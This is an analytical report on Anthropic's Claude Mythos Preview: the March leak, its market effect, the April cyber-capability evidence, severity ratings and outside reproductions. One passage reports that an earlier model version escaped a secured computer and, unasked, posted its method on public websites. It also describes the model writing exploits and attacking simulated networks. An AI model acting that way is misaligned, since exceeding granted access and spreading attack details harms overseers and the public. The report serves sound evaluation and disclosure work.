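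Reports differ on how far the cybersecurity sector fell overall. Maliarenko and Saifutdinova, citing Bloomberg figures on the news site Oninvest, reported that the Global X cybersecurity fund fell 6.1%, while Financial Express reported a fall of "more than 2.7%". The outlets may have used prices from different times of day. A similar iShares fund lost about 4% and recovered the full loss within the week, according to TradingPedia's *UBS Flags Cybersecurity Pullback as Entry Point Despite AI Attack Fears* (2026).

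Part of the loss had nothing to do with Anthropic. The war with Iran had pushed oil above $110 a barrel, and Reuters' *US stocks hit lowest close in over six months amid Middle East* (2026) recorded falls of 1.7% in the S&P 500 and 2.1% in the Nasdaq Composite that Friday, with software shares hit particularly hard. Airline shares fell 4.7% without any AI news, according to RTTNews' *U.S. Stocks Tumble To Lowest Closing Levels In Over Eight Months* (2026). If the four security companies had fallen only as much as the Nasdaq, they would still have lost about $5 billion of the $14.5 billion. The remaining $9.5 billion or so does not measure the leak's effect either, because shares in this sector often swing more than the index and had been falling all year.

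The timing and size of the fall make it likely that the leak contributed to it. It is less clear what investors feared. If Mythos made attackers stronger, companies would presumably buy more protection, which is why analysts quoted by Bloomberg called the sell-off a misreading. Investors may have worried instead that AI models would replace security products. The same shares had dropped on 20 February, when Anthropic launched Claude Code Security, a tool that scans code for flaws and suggests repairs. The Business Times' *Cyber stocks slide as Anthropic unveils Claude security tool* linked that fall to a wider fear of competition from AI companies. CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* reported that the shares fell again in April, after Anthropic had published evidence about Mythos and recruited several of the security companies as partners.

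| | 20 February: product launch | 27 March: leaked draft | A Thursday in April: after published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | −8% | −5.9% | −7.5% |
| Zscaler | −5.5% | −5.9% | −11.4% |
| Palo Alto Networks | – | −6.4% | −3.9% |

CrowdStrike's shares fell about as much over an ordinary product as they did over the March warning, which came without test results. The March fall is therefore very weak evidence of whether Anthropic's claims were true, although Tangermann took it as a sign that the risks "appear to have been real enough".

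### "Standard practice across the industry"

The spokesperson also described testing with a small group of early access customers as "standard practice across the industry". This was loosely true, since developers often let selected outsiders use a model before its release. Irregular and the US government's CAISI, for example, had both tested GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI. But they are evaluators and were looking for dangers, while an early access customer may only be finding out whether the model is worth buying.

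In March 2026, AI developers did not yet routinely withhold a finished general-purpose model from the public because of its hacking ability. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex to paying ChatGPT users immediately, even though it treated the model as High. In April, Fortune (2026) cited an Axios report that OpenAI planned to release an advanced cybersecurity system in phases, starting with a small group of partners. This suggests that the practice was spreading, but does not show that it was already standard in March.

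The two texts also explained the limited access differently. The statement said Anthropic was being "deliberate" because of the strength of the model's capabilities. The draft gave the same reason at greater length, and promised organisations "a head start" in securing their code, but it also said that the model was expensive to run and not ready for general release. A company with a costly product and limited computing power might start with a few customers even if the product were harmless. The spokesperson mentioned only the model's capabilities, the more flattering reason, and outsiders could not tell how much each reason counted.

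The spokesperson also did not say how many customers there were, what business they were in or what they were allowed to do with the model. The draft described a scheme for defenders, but the spokesperson did not say that the existing testers were defenders. Another leaked file described a retreat at an English manor house where European chief executives would be able to try unreleased Claude capabilities, though not necessarily Mythos. Both would count as early access, but only the scheme for defenders would do much for security.

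### What Anthropic could have had ready

Anthropic had a trained model, outside users and a dated draft, so a reporter was likely to ask about the model before long even without the leak. When Fortune asked, the company had hours to answer. A developer that has prepared nothing is likely to say too little or too much. If Anthropic had stayed silent, readers would have taken the draft as its settled view without knowing which sentences it meant to keep. "Step change" was a sales phrase that left readers to guess how large the change was. Repeating the draft's warning without evidence would have been no better, because being told that future models will outpace defenders doesn't help a security team decide what to fix first.

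Anthropic could have given a more useful answer using facts it probably already had. It could have said how many organisations were testing the model and why, which cyber tests it had run, how Mythos and Opus 4.6 had scored on one of them, and when it would publish the rest. It could also have said whether it stood by the claim that Mythos was far ahead of every other model. Anthropic might have objected that its testing was unfinished, but it could have labelled the score provisional. It had a stronger reason to keep quiet about specific flaws that maintainers had not yet fixed, but a benchmark score would not have revealed them.

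Anthropic's later announcement about another model was more specific. On 30 November 2026 it said it would delay its latest frontier model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Customers and defenders therefore knew the reason for the delay, its planned length and the month in which to check for an extension, although Anthropic alone would decide whether it was satisfied.

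## What Anthropic published about Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

On 7 April 2026, twelve days after Fortune reported the leak, Anthropic published three documents about the model, which it now called Claude Mythos Preview. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026), the announcement for the general public, said the model had found thousands of severe vulnerabilities, "including some in every major operating system and every major web browser". *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described the tests and some of the flaws for security researchers. The *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) has more than 240 pages, seven of which cover cyber risk.

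Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model to find and fix flaws in important software, under a scheme it named Project Glasswing. It did not plan to offer the model to the general public, and had never before published a system card for a model it was withholding in this way. In March, its spokesperson had claimed "meaningful advances" in cybersecurity without citing a test. In April, Anthropic named its tests, gave the previous model's results and described some of the new model's failures.

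### Two tests against Opus 4.6

In the first test, a model had to turn known flaws into working exploits. Claude Opus 4.6 had found the flaws in the part of Firefox 147 that runs code from web pages, and Mozilla had fixed them in Firefox 148. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 produced only two working exploits in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000. According to Carlini and colleagues, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control of the program in 29 more attempts.

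Carlini and colleagues did not say how many attempts Mythos Preview had, but Anthropic reported 250 in the system card, five for each of 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found. Mythos Preview therefore succeeded fully in 72.4% of attempts and at least partly in 84%. If partial control counts as success, Opus 4.6 scores 15.2%, according to *Section 3*, a third-party transcription of the card's cyber charts. By that measure Mythos Preview did five or six times as well as Opus 4.6, compared with about a hundred times as well for full exploits. An attacker needs the full exploit, so Anthropic had a reason to lead with the larger contrast.

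Anthropic found that nearly all of the 181 successes relied on the same two flaws, so it repeated the test without them. Mythos Preview still gained at least partial control in 85.2% of attempts, but full control in only 4.4%, according to *Firefox 147*, from the same transcription. Claude Sonnet 4.6, another Anthropic model, gained at least partial control more often than before, in 12% of attempts instead of 4.4%. Anthropic suspects that it had been working on two flaws that it could recognise but not exploit. Mythos Preview's ability to pick the two best flaws and exploit them reliably is an advance on Opus 4.6, which had the same two available. But the technical post did not explain how much the result depended on them. The system card mentioned the two flaws in its text and showed the fall in full control, from 72.4% to 4.4%, only in a chart.

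According to a footnote in the post, the exploits ran against a stand-in for the Firefox process that handles web pages, without the sandbox that isolates this process from the rest of the computer and without the browser's other extra protections. None of the 181 would have been enough to take over an ordinary user's computer. Later in the post, Carlini and colleagues say that all the exploits they discuss worked on "the fully hardened system, with all defenses enabled". That cannot include the Firefox test, so they presumably meant only the attacks on newly found flaws. The missing protections matter in practice. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes how an earlier change to Firefox's design defeated many attempts by AI models to escape the sandbox.

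The second test covered about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a programme that automatically tests open-source software. Anthropic ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into the code. It graded the worst crash from each run on a scale from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (full control over what the program does next).

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147, full exploit | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 in 250 attempts |
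| Firefox 147, at least partial control | 15.2% | 84.0% |
| Firefox 147 without the two most useful flaws, full exploit | About 0% | 4.4% |
| Open-source projects, levels 1 and 2 | Roughly 250 to 275 crashes | 595 crashes |
| Open-source projects, levels 3 and 4 | 1 crash | A handful |
| Open-source projects, level 5 | None | 10 targets |
| CyberGym, reproducing known flaws from a description | 67% | 83% |

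Mythos Preview took full control of ten targets out of 7,000 entry points, or about one in 700, so full control was still rare. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because if the two models had been equally good at this, the chance of all ten successes going to Mythos Preview would have been 1 in 1,024. Contamination is also unlikely, because all ten targets had the latest fixes. The main weakness is that Anthropic ran and graded the test itself and did not name the ten targets.

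Mythos Preview improved less on CyberGym, a public benchmark with 1,507 tasks. On Cybench, another public benchmark, it solved all 35 of the capture-the-flag challenges that Anthropic ran in every one of ten attempts, so those challenges can't measure further improvement. The model seems to have improved most at writing exploits. Carlini and colleagues say that Opus 4.6 already found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked, and they advise defenders to start searching with models that anyone can buy. Anthropic's reason for withholding Mythos Preview therefore depends mainly on the model's ability to exploit flaws after finding them.

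Anthropic used the phrase "step-change" again in the system card, this time about finding and exploiting flaws. It did not publish a trend for cyber ability, but a rise from about 1% or less to 72% in one generation would break from almost any trend, at least on this one test. It did calculate a trend for overall ability, using its own version of a public index that combines many benchmarks. Mythos Preview was above that trend, although the size of the gap varied considerably with the choice of data and method. Anthropic later reported results on the Firefox and OSS-Fuzz tests for a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, so readers can follow progress on them, although contamination could make the Firefox results harder to trust over time.

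### Evidence about flaws that nobody has fixed

Because the model scored close to the maximum on the benchmarks, Carlini and colleagues had it search current software for unknown flaws. This largely avoided the risk that the model had seen the answers in training. They put each program on a machine cut off from the internet, asked the model in a short paragraph to find a vulnerability, and ran many copies at once, each starting from a different file. Another copy then checked the reports and discarded trivial ones. Over 99% of the flaws had no fix in April, so Anthropic could not describe them without helping attackers. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this made some of their claims difficult to verify.

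The flaws that Anthropic could describe varied in importance. Its announcement led with a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine remotely, but not take it over. The second was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. Anthropic mentioned only in the technical post that this flaw was not critical and would be hard to exploit. The third example was more serious because the model had combined several flaws in Linux to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine.

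The most convincing case is a 17-year-old flaw in another operating system, FreeBSD, that let anyone on the internet take full control of certain servers. Mythos Preview found the flaw and wrote a working exploit without human help after the first request. Carlini and colleagues were fairly restrained in describing this result. They called the exploit relatively straightforward, explained that the usual protections happened not to apply, and noted that an outside company had already got Opus 4.6 to exploit the same flaw with human guidance.

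Carlini and colleagues also reported the model's failures. In several thousand scans of Linux, it found flaws that an attacker could trigger from another machine, but it could not exploit any of them remotely. It also found a flaw in a program that cloud companies use to keep customers' systems apart, but could not produce a working exploit for it either. They reported that the run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but warned that this figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", because the whole search took a thousand runs and cost nearly $20,000.

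Carlini and colleagues used old Linux flaws to show more advanced exploits safely. They gave Claude Mythos Preview a list of 100 flaws from 2024 and 2025. The model chose 40 as promising and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. Carlini and colleagues published the two exploits they thought best showed its abilities. Both need a setting that most hardened machines turn off. A footnote says the model referred to published exploit guides in a few cases. Carlini and colleagues doubt that memory explains the results because they had seen the model write equally sophisticated exploits for new flaws, though readers could not see those exploits.

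Carlini and colleagues gave no technical details for their boldest claim, about working exploits for every major browser. It is also unclear how much of the work people did. In the introduction, they credit the model with an exploit that combined four flaws and escaped a browser's sandbox. But in the browser section, they say the model found and combined the first flaws on its own, and that they then "worked with Mythos Preview to increase its severity".

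### How a hash commitment works

Carlini and colleagues partly made up for the missing details by publishing hash commitments for some of the flaws and exploits. A hash commitment is a short string of set length, computed from a secret document by a fixed rule that always produces the same string from the same document. Once the document is published, readers can compute the string themselves and check that it matches.

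As a simplified example of the procedure, suppose a tester finds that the online shop's order page doesn't check who is making a request, and her whole report is the word ORDER.

1. She gives each letter its number in the alphabet (15, 18, 4, 5, 18), multiplies each number by the letter's position in the word, and adds the results: 15 + 36 + 12 + 20 + 90 = 173. She keeps the last two digits, 73.
2. She publishes "73" and sends the report privately to the shop.
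3. Once the shop has repaired the page, she publishes the word ORDER.
4. Anyone can repeat the sum and get 73. If she had changed her story and published LOGIN instead, they would get 69 and know that she had switched reports.

This rule has only 100 possible results, so the tester could easily cheat by finding another word that gives 73. Anthropic used a standard function called SHA-3-224, which has about 2.7 × 10^67 possible results. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second document with the same fingerprint or to recover a document from its fingerprint. An outsider could still guess a very short document by trying every likely word, but not a long report or a program.

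If Anthropic publishes a document that matches an April hash, that proves it had the document in April. It could not have waited for someone else to find a flaw in June and then claimed the discovery. The hash does not prove that the document is correct, that the flaw is severe or that the model found it without help. Carlini and colleagues say in a footnote that the files "could be empty", and readers can judge the contents only when they see them. The post also lists only 15 hashes, and some flaws have separate hashes for a report and an exploit, so the hashes offer little support for a claim about thousands of flaws.

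### From 198 reports to a thousand critical flaws

Anthropic extrapolated the total number of critical and high-severity vulnerabilities from 198 of the model's reports, which its outside contractors had reviewed by hand. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if the remaining findings held up equally well, Anthropic would have found over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more high-severity ones.

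The sample was large enough for this purpose. The standard error of a proportion of 0.89 in a random sample of 198 is

√(0.89 × 0.11 / 198) ≈ 0.022,

which gives a 95% margin of about 4.4 percentage points either way. The true rate of agreement would probably lie between 85% and 93%, and the conclusion would hardly change anywhere in that range.

But Anthropic sorted the findings first and sent the most severe ones to the contractors, so the 198 reports were not a random sample. Most of the flaws in the post also involve errors in how a program uses memory, which software tools can confirm almost perfectly. Carlini and colleagues admit that they have no such check for mistakes in a program's logic, such as a login page that lets in the wrong people. They do not say whether the contractors saw the model's rating before choosing their own, which would have nudged them towards agreement.

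An average over all severity levels can also hide a poor result for the level that matters most. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of flaws found by Mythos Preview and its other models. As of 2 November, the dashboard compared the models' severity ratings with those of outside security firms for 1,868 findings.

| Model's rating | Findings | Firm gave the same rating | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
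| Critical | 302 | 170 | 56% |
| High | 1,128 | 1,079 | 96% |
| Medium | 404 | 367 | 91% |
| Low | 34 | 27 | 79% |
| All | 1,868 | 1,643 | 88% |

The overall rate is almost the same as in April, but the firms upheld only 56% of the critical ratings. If the model had rated about 1,120 further flaws critical in April, about 1,000 of them would really be critical at a rate of 89%, but only about 630 at 56%. Most of the others would still be serious, since the firms lowered 110 of the 132 disputed critical ratings by only one level, to high. The firms rated 189 flaws critical in all, including those they moved up from lower levels. Anthropic may still reach a thousand critical flaws, because reviewers have examined only a fraction of its findings, but it had not shown that many by November.

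Even the November table is probably too favourable to the model. It includes only findings on Anthropic's disclosure ledger, which lists flaws that the company has reported or plans to report. Anthropic prioritises severe flaws, so a finding that a firm has downgraded is less likely to be listed. Anthropic gave a broader and less favourable figure in an update of 22 May, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026). Reviewers checked 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real flaws, but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical. The model had rated 6,202 findings high or critical in total, so about 3,900 would be confirmed at that rate. This still supports the April claim of "thousands", but it suggests that the model's ratings were much less reliable than 89% agreement had implied.

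Maintainers have disagreed even more with the model's severity ratings. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared ratings for the flaws on the ledger that both the model and the maintainers had assessed. The model rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but he used Anthropic's own data. Anthropic attributes the gap to project-specific rules that maintainers apply and the model does not have. That seems reasonable, but it also means that the model's rating is a poor guide to how much a flaw matters to the software's users.

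### What the system card added

flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a blog post critical of Anthropic, complained that the cyber section of the system card contains no count of zero-days and no rate of false alarms. This is true, although Anthropic had put the count in the other two documents. The section is more useful for what it adds about limits and safeguards.

Anthropic had shared early versions of the model with outside testers, whom it did not name when reporting these results. They found that Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours, which no other leading model had done. Anthropic concluded that the model could attack "at least small-scale enterprise networks" on its own if their security was weak, with no active defenses and little monitoring. The model failed on a simulation of industrial control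 systems and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. Someone who had read only the announcement might have expected it to break into almost any system. Anthropic called the test results a lower bound, because the model was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

Anthropic also disclosed that it monitored its partners' use of the model for signs of misuse but did not block anything, so as not to hold up defensive work. The remaining risk therefore depended mostly on which partners Anthropic chose and how well it monitored them. Unlike OpenAI with GPT-5.3-Codex, Anthropic did not report how often its monitoring missed dangerous requests. Its Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold, and Anthropic said in a footnote that the policy had not required it to withhold the model, so the decision to do so was voluntary.

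The card also says the model might do harm without anyone asking it to, a danger the announcement left out. In one test, a simulated user told an earlier version to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model did both, then, without being told to, posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites. Anthropic stressed that the model had not reached its own weights or any internal systems. The company counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with earlier versions, and admitted that it had not known how risky those versions were when it first let staff use them.

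Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic reported that staff had credited the model with several major research contributions in its first weeks, but that colleagues who followed up found each one to be smaller than first thought or different in kind. Anthropic did not describe a similar check on the anecdotes in the technical post. For example, Carlini and colleagues write that engineers without security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit by morning. They do not say how often this happened or how many engineers got no exploit.

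### What Anthropic had delivered by November

In its announcement, Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days, by 6 July, on what it had learned and any fixes it could disclose. flyingpenguin's *Executive Summary for Claude Mythos Project Glasswing* (2026) advised readers to postpone any decision that depended on the Mythos claims until then. The May update, published on day 45, covered most of what Anthropic had promised, including the number of fixes, but Anthropic called it "initial" and did not say whether it was the promised report. In June, Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

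Maintainers fixed flaws more slowly than Anthropic reported them. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published in June, counted 1,596 reported flaws of all severities and 97 fixes. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 fixes, or about 12%. It had sent 3,225 of those reports without an outside review, and it warns that they may include false alarms. Its list of candidate flaws had grown to 37,966, and more than 98% of them had no known fix, much as in April.

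Schneier (2026) argued in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that the low number of fixes and the lack of detail amounted to a request to "trust us". Anthropic had a good reason to keep unfixed flaws secret, and the delay in fixing them was at least partly due to overworked volunteers. Its poor record-keeping is harder to excuse. Garrity reported that the company did not update its ledger between 22 May and a bulk update about five months after the launch. At that point the dashboard listed 421 fixes and the ledger only 202. He also found 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them.

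Carlini and colleagues had separately promised to replace each of the 15 hashes with a link to the document behind it within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the people responsible for the software. For flaws reported by 7 April, the deadline was 20 August at the latest. Anthropic did not publish the report dates, so outsiders could not work out when each document was due. The post still showed the hashes in mid-July, which was within the limit for any flaw reported in March or later.

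By November, the dashboard described flaws that closely resemble some of those in the April post. One is in Firecracker, a program for running virtual machines, and others would give an ordinary user of Linux or FreeBSD greater control of the machine. These descriptions are not enough to check the April hashes, which requires the exact original files, because changing a single comma produces a different hash. The ledger's hashes don't help either, because Anthropic computes them with a longer version of the function, SHA-3-512, and from the details of each finding instead of the original files. Anthropic takes the ledger's dates from its records and says that they can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. A hash proves nothing about the time before it was public, so these dates are weaker evidence than they look. The dashboard's list of public vulnerability records,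 which covers open-source software, did not include a web browser, although browser makers may have published their own fixes.

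## Outside checks of the Mythos claims, and the charge of marketing

Most of the flaws Anthropic had counted could not yet be checked by outsiders, but a few outsiders could test the model. The UK's AI Security Institute ran Claude Mythos Preview on its own puzzles and simulated networks, and published the results within about a week of Anthropic's announcement. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag puzzles. No model could solve puzzles at that level before April 2025.

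A harder test used a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take people about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

With only ten attempts, Mythos Preview would still have had all three successes about 10% of the time if the two models had been equally good. The average number of steps is better evidence because it takes the failed attempts into account.

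UK AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it was inside. In the test, UK AISI had told the model to attack and had given it access to the network. Nobody was defending the network, which lacked security tools that real companies often have, and the model lost nothing by setting off alerts. UK AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. Anthropic had drawn almost the same conclusion in its system card. The model also failed to complete a second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial site. But it got stuck on the ordinary computer systems there, so the failure is little evidence of how it would handle industrial equipment.

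The token budget may have made Mythos Preview look weaker than it was. UK AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, while the model was still making progress. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Willison (2026) repeated the concern that defenders may have to spend more on finding flaws than attackers do. He also wrote that the evaluation supports Anthropic's claims about how well the model identifies vulnerabilities. It supports them only partly, because UK AISI tested the model on systems it had built with weaknesses to find, which is a different task from finding thousands of unknown flaws in software that people use.

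### Whether Mythos was "far ahead"

In the draft that leaked in March, Anthropic called Mythos "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". By May, UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview, and its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives results that make the claim harder to defend.

| Model | The Last Ones, attempts completed | Cooling Tower, attempts completed |
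|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones as often as the first version of Mythos Preview. The newer version succeeded on only three more attempts than GPT-5.5. If those two models were equally good, a gap at least that large in either direction would appear in more than a third of such comparisons. Cooling Tower separates the models a little more clearly, since only the newer Mythos Preview has completed it.

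*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research organisation Epoch AI, says that some of the disagreement about Mythos came from confusing two versions of the model. Some of the published tests used an early version, but Anthropic's partners received a much stronger one on 7 April. People who said that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview were often right about the early version. UK AISI's first report apparently described the early version too, and so understated the capabilities of the model the partners already had.

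When Anthropic wrote the draft, GPT-5.5 was not yet out, and the claim was roughly fair for the models outsiders could use. But Anthropic could not test its rivals' unreleased models, so it could not know whether the claim held for "any other AI model". A claim like this needs a date and a list of the models compared, because a lead may last only weeks.

In June, OpenAI took first place on the CyberGym benchmark. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reported that an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, the version for security work, scored 85.6%, against 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5, which had just succeeded Mythos Preview. The difference is about 27 of 1,507 tasks. Epoch AI considers the benchmark essentially exhausted. It found that about 5% of the task descriptions are too vague and that the instructions do not make clear that only the described flaw counts. The result is therefore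 very weak evidence of which company's model is better at hacking.

### On trend overall, above it on exploits

Whether Mythos Preview was a "step change" depends on which of several trends it is compared with. UK AISI estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In February 2026, it estimated that time horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above that trend.

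By then, however, the test was almost too easy for the models. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Even with a tight limit on tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. UK AISI could not tell whether the two models, one from Anthropic and the other from OpenAI, were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

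In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, published in May, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, wrote that Mythos was "not actually far off trend" on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks of general ability. He relied on a graph by the writer Ramez Naam. According to a discussion on Benjamin Todd's newsletter page, Epoch had not published an official score, although outsiders believed the model was on trend. Anthropic's own version of the index had put the model above trend, but it probably used more internal benchmarks, so outsiders could not fully check it.

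Marcus may well be right about general ability, but that does not settle the question of cyber ability. Epoch AI built a separate index from about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test how well a model builds exploits. On it, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. The intervals overlap, so the size of the lead is uncertain, but even the low end for Mythos Preview is above the trend.

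A model can be on trend overall and far above it in one skill simply because an index combines many skills. Suppose an index is the average of ten skills, and each new generation of models usually gains 10 points in all of them. A new model gains 10 points in nine skills and 40 in writing exploits. Its average gain is

(9 × 10 + 40) / 10 = 13 points.

If earlier generations often strayed from the trend by three or four points, 13 would not count as a break, even though the model is 30 points above the trend in the skill that worries security teams. Epoch's index is more complicated than an average, but it can hide a jump in a single skill in the same way.

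Counts of finished exploits may also overstate ordinary progress, because an exploit works only if all of its parts work. Suppose an exploit requires ten steps, and a model succeeds at each step 70% of the time, independently of the others. It completes the exploit in about 3% of attempts (0.7^10). If its success rate per step rises to 90%, it completes the exploit in about 35% of attempts (0.9^10), a twelvefold rise from fairly steady progress on each step. This would fit Anthropic's Firefox results, in which the new model's advantage was much larger for full exploits than for partial control. Even if this explains the jump, the added capability would be just as useful to an attacker.

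Newer benchmarks support the claim about exploits. Anthropic has said that when it released Mythos Preview, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure the model. Academic researchers have since published ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, and ExploitGym, which uses 898 flaws in the same part of Chrome, Linux and other programs. Mythos Preview outperformed every other model tested on each benchmark. Anthropic worked with the researchers to measure its model, so neither result is fully independent. ExploitGym also switches off standard protections, which ExploitBench leaves on, so it is a less realistic test of attacks on real computers.

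### What other models found in the same code

Anthropic's claim about finding flaws has attracted stronger objections. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort described giving small, cheap models, most of which anyone can download, the code containing two of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. All eight found the FreeBSD flaw, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder. One model worked out the whole problem, another worked out part of it, and a third classified the code as secure.

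Fort founded AISLE, which sells a system that uses a range of AI models to find and fix flaws. He therefore has a commercial interest in his conclusion that the system around the model matters more than the model. AISLE has a good record, with more than 180 externally confirmed vulnerabilities by its own count, but it did not find all of them with small models.

The main weakness of the test is that Fort gave the models the faulty piece of code, often with hints, whereas Mythos Preview had started from whole programs. A commenter in the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared this to the difference between finding a needle in a haystack and telling a needle from a single straw. Fort acknowledged this limit and argued that a well-designed system would narrow the search before calling on the model. He may be right, but he didn't test that stage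 here.

False alarms are a bigger problem. After a reader objected, Fort ran six of the models on the FreeBSD code before and after its repair, three times on each version. The models reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code and in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. A program that calls everything vulnerable would also have scored 18 out of 18 on the faulty code. At that rate of false alarms, a model that searched 1,000 functions, one of them faulty, would report the real flaw along with about 666 false ones. The rate on ordinary code is probably lower, because a repaired function looks a lot like the faulty one. Fort took the result as further evidence that a good system must sort the model's reports.

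Fort also did not test whether the small models could build an exploit. He asked them to explain how one might work. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares this to describing a lockpick without making one. None of the models found the method Mythos Preview used to get around a tight limit on the size of the attack, although several suggested alternatives that Fort found plausible. He concedes that a model like Mythos is ahead of the others at this kind of engineering, but thinks the gap would narrow if he gave them proper tools.

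*We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* describes a fairer test by another security company, Vidoc Security. The company used GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, two leading models already on sale, with a standard procedure for reviewing code in sections. It reproduced the FreeBSD and OpenBSD findings and one in Botan, an encryption library, but called its overall result "more mixed". According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs and GPT-5.4 in none. In another encryption library, both models identified the right part of the code but misunderstood the rule it broke.

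Vidoc spent less than $30 to scan each file, which is cheap if you already know which file contains the flaw. At that price, scanning a project with 10,000 files could cost up to $300,000, not including the work of sorting out false alarms. A proper comparison would give Mythos Preview and a public model the same whole programs and the same budget, then count the real flaws and false alarms each found. Vidoc and AISLE could not do this because Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview.

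Ben Harris, chief executive of the security company watchTowr, went further than Vidoc. He told CNBC, in remarks that Claw Times repeated, that people were getting "very, very similar results" through "clever orchestration of public models". Anthropic's own researchers had partly agreed, since they advised defenders to start searching with models already on sale. The reproductions are good evidence that Mythos Preview was not the only model that could have found these flaws, but weak evidence about the model's ability to exploit them.

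### What maintainers and partners reported

One of the least impressive results came from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability in curl and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that the model found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. He was in a good position to judge and had no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic.

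But curl is an unusually hard test. People have audited it heavily, and several AI tools had already searched it, so there may have been little left to find. AISLE says that it alone has reported five vulnerabilities there. The result therefore suggests that the earlier tools combined were already very good. It doesn't show how Mythos Preview would compare with any one of them on less thoroughly searched code. The maintainers also remarked that there were not many false alarms. Four of the five findings were false alarms, but four is a small number for a busy project to check.

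Partners in Project Glasswing were more enthusiastic. Epoch AI collected their accounts:

- Mozilla rated the model as highly as elite human researchers, but said it had not found entirely new kinds of flaw.
- Cloudflare, which protects websites, reported few false alarms and said the model could combine minor flaws into a serious attack.
- Palo Alto Networks said that leading models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in less than three weeks. It included OpenAI's models in that statement.
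- Amazon's cloud business said that Mythos Preview was better than earlier models and had helped it strengthen some of its best-tested code.

Anthropic had given these companies free use of the model, and some of them sell protection against the attacks it might enable. Even so, if they were only advertising, we would not expect Mozilla to make its statement about kinds of flaw or Palo Alto to include a rival's models.

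In public records, the number of high and critical vulnerabilities reported at 21 notable organisations was 2.42 times the 2025 average in April and 3.62 times in May. The timing fits the launch of Mythos Preview, but a greater search effort could also explain the rise. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for searching, and OpenAI was paying for similar work. If the organisations put four times as much effort into searching in May and found 3.6 times as many flaws, they found no more per unit of effort than before.

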